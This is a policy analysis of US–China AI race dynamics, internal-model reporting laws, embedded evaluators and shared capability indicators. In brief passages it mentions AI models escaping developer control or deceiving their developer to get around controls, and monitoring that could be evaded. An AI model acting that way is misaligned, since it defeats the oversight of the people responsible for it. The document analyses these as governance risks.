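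The model assumes that a hidden system brings no benefit and causes no harm until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's use of its own models in research show that this assumption doesn't hold for frontier AI. The danger from a hidden model gives a firm less reason to cheat, but the model's help with research gives the firm more reason to, since the secret lead would grow faster than (1 − g) × L.

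Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by admitting an outside evaluator, such as METR, to track their internal progress. This would help a rival company only if the evaluator told the rival enough to detect a race. METR's public report on Anthropic provided some of that information, though some of its facts were months old when it was published.

### What people do in race games

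These models predict how perfectly rational players would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player further ahead at the end won a prize.

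Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the game. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose the unsafe option in six of nine rounds would face a 40 percent risk.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90 percent group chose the unsafe option about as often as those in the 60 percent group, and people who showed a taste for risk in a separate test didn't choose it more often than others. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made after the first round.

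The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Position mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, players who were further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices.

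The game's rules may explain the effect of falling behind, even if players did not fear losing. A player who expected to lose the prize faced no risk from unsafe choices, since only players who won or tied could lose their earnings. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, so a player well behind would do best to choose them. A state that trails in AI is in a different position if an accident in its own laboratories could harm it.

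The experiment also can't show whether information makes a race safer, because every player could always see the opponent's last choice and progress. Imitation does suggest one risk of openness, that people who see a rival cut corners will do the same. But players were also more likely to be safe after seeing a safe choice. If players couldn't see each other's choices, they would have to guess, and the result would depend on how suspicious they were. A version that hid this information from half of the pairs would test the theories directly.

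*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, offers richer but looser evidence, drawn from the experience of people who ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, over four years. Racing tended to destabilise the games. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity also played an important part.

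These observations are useful for finding problems that a simple model leaves out, such as theft or a sudden crisis. But they are poor evidence about the effect of information, because the facilitators were reporting what they had seen, the designers' views of AI shaped the rules, and the study didn't compare games in which players knew more with games in which they knew less.

### Which assumptions fit the United States and China

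The models disagree mostly because they describe different races and different kinds of information.

| Model | Type of race | Whose technology can cause disaster | What players might learn | Effect of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One decision | The winner's | Each other's capability | Usually more danger if enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | One decision, with luck | The winner's | Each other's capability | Less danger unless the race is very decisive |
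| Roussel and colleagues | One decision | The winner's | How far apart they are | Possibly a less stable pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh on stopping | Continuing | The leader's | That a rival has stopped | Less danger, except at some levels of distrust |
| Fudenberg and Koh on slowing down | Continuing | The leader's | A rival's hidden progress | Easier slowdown if risk is moderate |

Models of a continuing race fit the two countries better than models of a single decision, because their companies release new AI models every few months and either government could respond to what the other does. Information usually helps in a continuing race because it lets a state reward restraint and punish cheating, whereas in a single decision it can only change the state's guess about the gap. The single-decision models would fit better if one country could soon gain a lead that the other could never close,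 for example through AI that rapidly improves itself. Officials who expect this have more reason to fear a visibly close race.

The assumption that only the leader can cause a disaster fits less well, because a Chinese open-weight model that trails the frontier can still help criminals everywhere. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed their model so that the loser's safety also counts, states took less care because each bears only part of the responsibility. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their own capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety counts, unless they already had more than enough reason to be careful.

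Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which existing technology remains risky after both firms stop developing it. Firms then gain less by stopping, and if the risk is high but no longer rising, nothing discourages them from continuing. This variant fits AI better, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if having a second advanced firm adds to the danger, one firm's decision to stop could encourage the other to race for longer, because racing would become safer.

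Washington and Beijing can usually judge each other's released models within weeks, and this kind of information can make a close race worse. Information about whether the other side has paused training would help them slow down together, but it is hard to get because a pause looks much like a long release delay.

None of the models treats a country as a collection of companies. The American government may not know how strong its own companies' internal AI systems are, so it falls somewhere between two of the cases Armstrong and colleagues describe. Their model also suggests that extra competitors increase the danger when everyone's capability is public. A government that learned its rival had slowed down might be unable to make its own companies slow down too, and companies that compete at home could keep racing even if both governments wanted to stop.

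The models also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the table of deployment delays, a government that put the yearly risk at 4 percent would race even with perfect information about its rival, while one that put it at 11 percent could slow down with almost none. If Washington and Beijing held those two beliefs, better information about each other's AI models wouldn't be enough to bring them to the same decision, and they would also need to share evidence about the risk.

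## Rules that make developers report unreleased models

To estimate the true gap, a government has to know how good its own country's best models are, including unreleased ones. But Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. State and European rules make companies report some of the risks from internal models, but very little about what those models can do.

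### What a government would need to know

To put dates on American progress, Washington would need to know which models each company has trained, how they score on a common set of tests and when they first reached those scores. It would also want to know how much compute the companies use and how much of their research the models now do, since both affect how fast the lead will change.

American reporting rules would remove only the uncertainty about American delays. In the earlier example, uncertainty about both countries' delays meant the true gap could be from five to 13 months. If American companies reported a delay of exactly two months, the range would narrow to between six and ten months.

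The US government can learn something about unreleased models by asking developers. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government had almost finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release. It was unclear what would count as a frontier model or whether companies could refuse in practice. Such a review would miss any model a company kept for its own staff.

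Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a regulator can't request documents about a system it doesn't know exists. Users, researchers and journalists all reveal things about a released model, but an internal model produces no such signals. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to people outside the company. A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the request, possibly without anyone noticing.

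### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. An internal model therefore needs no such report.

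The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model escaped its developer's control. The summaries are confidential, and a company could comply without giving a model's test scores or the date its training ended.

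Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it might not have qualified unless OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers amended it to match California's more closely and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and requires internal-use summaries every quarter unless the state agrees to another schedule.

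The two laws also differ on what the federal government can learn. New York's regulator may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law lists only incident reports and employee reports among the documents the state may share with the federal government, although Kwon and Casper describe it as similar to New York's. Federal officials trying to estimate the gap may therefore never see a summary that OpenAI files in California.

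New York also requires large developers to register, and it opened a portal for this in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A registration covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models.

Both states define a frontier model by training compute, which is a poor guide to capability. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-5 and the main training runs for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. The laws also count compute from later training, which would raise the totals, but a company with efficient methods could still build a strong model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definition.

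### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. But it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use, so Kwon and Casper find it unclear whether the law covers a model that a company uses internally to do real work.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act, goes further by asking them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But they have to give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

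The Act also requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Of all the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to giving early warning of a new model. However, it applies to companies that put models on the market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model intended only for internal use.

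China's main rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal models.

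Even without a specific law, Chinese officials could presumably ask companies about unreleased models, since they can direct those companies on critical matters. Beijing may therefore know at least as much about its own companies as Washington knows about American ones.

| Rule | Covers purely internal models? | What companies must report | To whom, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
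| California, SB 53 | Partly | Summaries of risk from internal use; serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services, usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks, reports on released models, yearly totals of incidents from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Partly | The same, plus registration | Department of Financial Services, usually quarterly; incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, with yearly reports from 2028 |
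| EU, AI Act and code | Unclear | Safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed report once a model is on the market | EU AI Office, with updates after major changes; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Some summaries |
| China, interim measures | No | Security assessment and filing | Internet regulator, before public launch | A list of registered services |

### How an internal model can escape these rules

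Companies decide when many of these duties apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Under the EU code, a company updates its report when it has reason to think its previous safety argument no longer holds. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can change through daily training and new tools. If the company considers each change minor, a model it assessed in January could be much more capable by March without triggering a new report.

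Quarterly reports can also miss a model entirely. If a company holds a model for d days before release and reports every 90 days, the chance that a report falls within that period is:

chance = d / 90, up to a maximum of 1

A model held for four weeks, the minimum for GPT-5, would have about a 31 percent chance of being internal when a report was due. One held for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was before Anthropic announced it, would have a 47 percent chance. Only models held for three months or longer would always appear in a report.

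Regulators can also do little to check what they receive. California and New York ask for summaries, not the test data behind them. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing the ban would require evidence from another source, such as an employee. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, while New York's RAISE Act has no similar provision.

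California's law has produced little public evidence about internal models in its first year, because the summaries are confidential and the first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports the law's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while officials verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

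### Proposals for better reports

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, published an early study of internal use, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in 2025. It proposed that developers write a system card before they start using a model internally and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. The study noted that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries already face rules on how they handle products before sale. Under this proposal, a government would learn that a model with certain abilities exists on a certain date, which is the most useful fact for measuring the gap.

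In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code. A company would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. Most reports could be limited to the strongest or riskiest model. Because a new model would trigger the report, the filing date would show roughly when the company first had the model, which a quarterly schedule does not.

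Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 questions for companies to answer about their internal models, in four categories. The capability questions include how the models score on a few public tests, how they differ from public models, and what share of the computing used to run the company's models goes to them. The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews. The safety questions concern monitoring and attempts to defeat it, and the governance questions include who has access and which uses the company forbids. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

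The list of questions is designed to reveal danger, so it is less useful for measuring a country's lead. Charnock and colleagues gave lower priority to asking how long each model had been in internal use, which an analyst needs to know to calculate the release delay. Only one of the four questions they would ask first concerns capability, and a company could answer it in general terms.

Charnock and colleagues also define internal models differently from most of the literature. They include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. That definition is sensible for safety, but a government measuring hidden progress would need companies to report unreleased models separately.

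Several federal proposals would give the government more information about AI development. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Knowing how companies use AI in research would help officials judge how fast a lead might grow, but not how large it is.

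### Outside evaluators inside the companies

So far, the public has learned more about internal models from outsiders whom companies invited to examine them than from any law. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks of internal use across companies.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because problems such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in arise much earlier in development.

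Anthropic announced the first results on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information from their reports and has no veto over publication. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, METR can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

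Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose than METR by publishing unwelcome findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies pledged at the end of September to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is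 voluntary, and companies keep considerable control over what the auditors see and which risks they investigate.

Evaluators also have no general duty to tell the government what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The government would then learn whether the tests supported a claim, but not necessarily how capable the model was.

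A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. CNA reports that the bill would also override certain state laws, such as California's. Depending on which provisions it overrode, California could lose its quarterly summaries even as the federal government began receiving emergency reports.

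### What a report gives away

Beijing can also read a public report on an internal model. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a report could reveal a new training run long before the model's release, or show that a company had moved much of its compute to internal research, which might push competitors to do the same. Details of monitoring could help an intruder avoid it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written in January 2025, concedes that hiding a model's existence provides some security. It compares responsible disclosure to the handling of software flaws, which researchers reveal only after giving the owner time to fix them. But METR argues that the public deserves to know which risks companies are imposing on it.

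The case for secrecy is strongest for training methods and security arrangements, which a rival or thief could use directly. It is weaker for test scores and dates, because thieves already have good reason to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic hold better models than they sell, and a score can encourage competitors but doesn't show them how to match it. A government that mainly wanted to help both countries judge the gap could therefore publish scores and dates and keep the rest confidential.

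### Confidential, late and approximate reports

Confidential reports can inform the home government without helping its rival. But Beijing would know that American officials had an estimate it couldn't see, and it might assume the worst. Washington also couldn't use a confidential report to convince Beijing that American companies had paused. Sharing the reports more widely increases the risk of theft. If five offices held a report and each had a 3 percent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be about 14 percent.

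Publishing a report late hides the newest models, but a rival can still estimate recent progress by extrapolating from earlier results. This works better for steady progress than for sudden jumps, which a worried rival most wants to know about. Someone in Beijing who extrapolated American progress on CAISI's scale from the six months to February 2026 would have expected a rise of fewer than 100 points by April, but the actual rise was about 260.

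Delays also make it harder to verify a joint slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the invented numbers used earlier, a slowdown at a yearly risk of 5.5 percent could hold with up to five months of hidden progress. A quarterly report describes events up to three months old, so the government would have to publish it within two months to meet that limit.

Companies could also report a range instead of an exact score. At CAISI's average rate of about 55 points a month, a range 110 points wide would hide about two months of progress. Observers learn more when a model moves from one range to the next, because they then know that its score has just passed the boundary. Wider ranges reduce this problem, but they also give the public less information.

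None of the three methods would give Washington any information about Chinese models, though they might give Beijing some about American ones. China's published rules don't require its companies to report internal models even to their own government, and American state laws have little power over a company in Hangzhou. If Washington published its companies' release delays and China did nothing similar, Beijing would know the American half of the formula, but Washington would still have to guess the Chinese half.

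## Proposals for shared public indicators of national AI capability

The United States and China could agree on a shared indicator, a regularly published measurement that treats both countries the same way, instead of relying on each country's own reporting rules. Several existing measurements could be a starting point, but most miss models that developers keep private and do not let anyone test.

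### What an indicator has to do

Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are already hard to reconcile. In June 2026 Axios reported that Chinese models had largely erased America's advantage according to Stanford University's AI Index, while David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Readers couldn't tell whether the two estimates reflected different views of the models or only different ways of measuring them.

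A useful indicator would test both countries' best models on the same questions, with the same software and the same limits on how long a model can work. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. If an analyst took one country's score from CAISI and the other's from a different tester, the gap between them would reflect differences in testing as well as in the models.

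Companies shouldn't be able to raise their scores by training on the questions, and publishers shouldn't be able to drop results they dislike. Publishers should also state how far off their estimates could be, including because of their choice of tests. CAISI's margin of error on V4's score equalled about two weeks of progress, but its estimate of the lag later shrank by two months, and a change of tests may explain part of that. If each estimate of the lag could be wrong by two months, the difference between two of them could be wrong by almost three (√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8). A fall from eight months to six would then be weak evidence that China was catching up.

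The indicator has to be published soon enough for officials to act on it, and both capitals have to believe it, because a figure that only Washington accepts can't reassure Beijing. It also mustn't reveal training methods or working attacks. Some of these aims conflict. Keeping the test questions private makes cheating harder, for example, but it also prevents the other side from checking whether the test is fair.

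### Test suites and combined indices

A government body could run a fixed set of private tests on every important new model, much as CAISI does. CAISI's chart of the two countries' progress draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but CAISI ran only nine of its tests on V4. The statistical method can place models on one scale even when they were given different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI also ran only part of its hacking test on V4 and estimated the full score from that. Running fewer or partial tests saves time but adds error.

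In its latest full estimate, CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the best American models. The estimate covers only released models, so models that companies keep for internal use don't affect it. American companies could let CAISI test their unreleased models, but including these without Chinese equivalents would distort the comparison. Suppose the best internal models in both countries were two months ahead of the public ones. If CAISI could test only the American internal models, its estimate would rise from six months to eight, although the actual gap would still be six.

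A fixed test suite also becomes less useful as models approach full marks, and replacing its tests makes old and new results harder to compare. Testers can reduce this problem by running both sets of tests on the same models for a while.

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so a company gains less by training for any one of them. Epoch is a private institute, which may make it easier for Beijing to trust than the American government. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited Epoch's estimate of a gap of six to seven months between the United States and China. However, any contamination in the underlying tests carries over to the index, and Epoch can't add a model until someone has published scores for it.

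The same method can work inside a company. METR, for example, used Anthropic's version of the index to study unreleased models. A national indicator could therefore include an internal model if the model's developer ran the tests and let an outsider check them.

### Task length, research automation and computing power

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is easier to understand than an index score. METR can also measure it for unreleased models, as it did for Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. But METR had too few long tasks to measure that model precisely. If horizons double every four months, the confidence interval for its horizon spans about 11 months of progress, longer than most estimates of the gap between the two countries.

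Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to calibrate because METR needs to know how long skilled people take to complete them. Fifty new tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting each one, would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. By the time METR finished, those tasks might be too easy for the latest models too.

Anthropic has published a different kind of measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company said in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The measure includes work done with internal models, so an unreleased model could raise the figure even if outsiders didn't know the model existed. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a rise came from a better model or from staff handing over more work.

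Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't easily check the models' judgement of who led a project. The 26 percent figure is also hard to convert into speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's estimates imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The difference may arise because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or because the two measures aren't comparable. A Chinese company that defined "leads" more generously could report a higher share with a weaker model.

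Chips and electricity give a fairer comparison, because a megawatt is the same in both countries. They might reveal preparations for a large training run, but they are a poor guide to how good the resulting model is, as DeepSeek's V3 showed.

The table rates the five candidates against the requirements. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Same terms for both countries | Hard to game | Speed | Error | Trust in both capitals | Could register an unreleased model |
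|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test suite | Mostly, for released models | Good with private tests | Weeks | Moderate | Weak | If the developer gives access |
| Combined index | Mostly, for released models | Fair | Weeks | Moderate | Fair | If the developer runs it internally |
| Task length | Mostly | Fair | Weeks | Very large for the best models | Fair | If the developer gives access |
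| Research automation | No, one company so far | Poor | Months | Unknown | Weak | Indirectly |
| Chips and power | Mostly | Fair | Months | Moderate | Fair | No |

Publishers could keep training methods secret under all five if they released only totals and scores. Getting comparable access to internal models in both countries is harder.

### Joint and neutral testing

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched the model, so two governments can work together quickly. The institutes were less able to test K3 in the same way as other models, because its hosting limited which tests they could run. The UK and US are also close allies, so their agreement may not persuade Beijing.

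A wider international network of AI safety institutes was launched in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In a first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same open-weight Meta model and compared results. The exercise would be easy to repeat with a Chinese institute, since both sides could download the model and neither would have to reveal anything. If their scores differed, they could find the cause before discussing anything more sensitive.

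China has organisations that could take part. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings several Chinese research institutions together for exchanges with foreign institutes. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has a monitoring platform that compares Chinese and foreign models on risks such as hacking and biological weapons, which gives Chinese readers a comparison that doesn't come from the American government. The platform covers models that outsiders can already use, so it provides no information about internal ones.

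A neutral third party could hold the private questions and run the tests. The organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear explosions shows how this might work. It collects data from stations around the world and shares them with its member states, including the United States and China. But those stations can detect an explosion without the cooperation of the country responsible, whereas a neutral AI tester would see an internal model only if the developer allowed it. The tester would also need computing power, security and staff whom neither government could pressure.

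### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have been trying to talk about AI since 2023. Their first formal meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

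The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

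Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, came closest to mentioning measurement. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would reveal much less than exchanging results, but it would help each side interpret the other's published scores, and the two might eventually settle on some common tests.

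The agenda described by people close to the Chinese negotiators did not include capability. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: how to classify risks, how to report incidents, and how to involve more countries. On incidents, the account wanted the two sides to agree on what they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't.

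Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the regional summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

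UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the round took place on the 27th or whether anyone raised measurement. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common pre-release tests could also supply data for an indicator.

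The incident channel might reveal something about capability, though neither side designed it for that. If Washington told Beijing that an internal model had broken into a Chinese network, Beijing would learn that the model existed and roughly how well it could hack. Companies and governments would therefore have a reason to report as little as possible.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree when to notify each other and appoint technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If the same staff later handled test results, the two countries would not need a second channel for the indicator.

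### How long monitoring can keep up

An indicator would matter most if the two countries agreed to pause, because each would want to know quickly if the other had cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as it gets closer. Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates for America or China.

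Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the example compute doubles every six months. If the follower began cheating on the first day, it would catch up with the leader after 12 months. If it began a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it began two years in, only 5.7. Monitoring that took ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the cheating began a year in, the follower would overtake the leader before it was detected.

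Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. Let m be the monthly rate at which monitors would discover a breach, and w the number of months in which the other side could still respond. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for all that time is e^(−m × w). In the example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and cheating without discovery is worth 2.2 more. A country that is caught ends up in the race and gains nothing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

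2.2 × e^(−m × w) ≤ 1.5, or m ≥ 0.383 / w

With 12 months to respond, the monitors need a rate of about 0.032 a month, and halving the response time doubles the rate they need. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. In the example, that limits the rate to 0.056 a month, which is enough only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the original limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

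Deterrence in this sense is not very reassuring, because at the minimum rate a cheat would still have a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. Cutting that chance to 20 percent at the start of the pause would take a rate of about 0.134, more than twice what either country would pay for.

These results suggest how often evaluators should publish an indicator. If they published every three months and took a month to prepare the figures, a breach could go unreported for up to four months. That would leave at least eight months to respond at the start of Gan's pause, but less than two months once the pause had lasted two years. Evaluators would therefore need to publish more often later in the pause than in its first year.

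Choosing the right amount of monitoring also requires accurate estimates of both the gap and the follower's compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An indicator that reported only the six-month lag would not show this difference.

The dates deserve little weight because Gan had no evidence on which to base the payoffs. The claim that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more robust. The model treats any overtaking during the pause as decisive, although in the same example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. It also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that monitoring uses only resources. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can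 threaten a country's security, but leaves that risk out of the model. For AI, the risk may be a bigger drawback than the expense of inspectors.

### A possible package

A workable indicator could start with a test of released models. An American and a Chinese institute would each write half of the questions and keep them private. Before any testing, each institute would publish a hash of the file containing its questions and scoring rules. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The institutes would use each set of questions once and then publish it with its scoring rules, so that outsiders could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the test. A neutral host would run the models, using official test accounts for closed ones so that companies didn't suspect the tester of trying to copy their models.

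Splitting the questions would expose bias. If Chinese models trailed by nine months on the American-written half and by four on the Chinese-written half, the institutes would publish both figures, and the difference would show how much the measured gap depended on who wrote the questions. The institutes would also publish separate results for hacking, science, programming and office work.

The indicator would cover internal models in a second stage. Evaluators inside each company would run the same tests on its strongest internal model each quarter and report only a range of scores and the month in which the company first reached that range. To avoid giving one side an advantage, each country would send its report to the neutral host, which would wait for both before publishing either. Each government would also declare its total AI compute, which the other could compare with satellite images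 and chip sales.

The first stage meets most of the requirements. It would use the same tests for both countries, publish results within weeks and keep training methods secret. A company could still train its models on questions similar to those in the tests, and both institutes would be under pressure from their governments.

The second stage is much weaker. A company could withhold a model from the evaluators or make little effort to get its best performance, so the evaluators would also need to see the company's own scores. METR has that kind of access at Anthropic, but no evaluator is publicly known to have it at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Ranges would also hide changes of a month or two. If AI research kept speeding up, each quarterly report would miss more progress than the last, and the evaluators could use a common version of Anthropic's measure to decide when to publish more often.

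The two governments could begin the first stage without a treaty, since it needs little more than two institutes, a host and some computing power. The second stage would need more trust than they have.

### Objections to a shared indicator

Politicians could use the indicator to argue for racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in America's lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. He could lose that leeway if the indicator showed a smaller lead than he expected.

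Supporters can reply that politicians already quote figures for the gap, usually without a margin of error, and that a shared range would make exaggeration easier to expose. This is a good answer to the worry about false alarms, but it doesn't help if the gap really is small, because a trusted figure could then cause more alarm than a doubtful one. In some models of races, rivals that can see they are close may take more risks.

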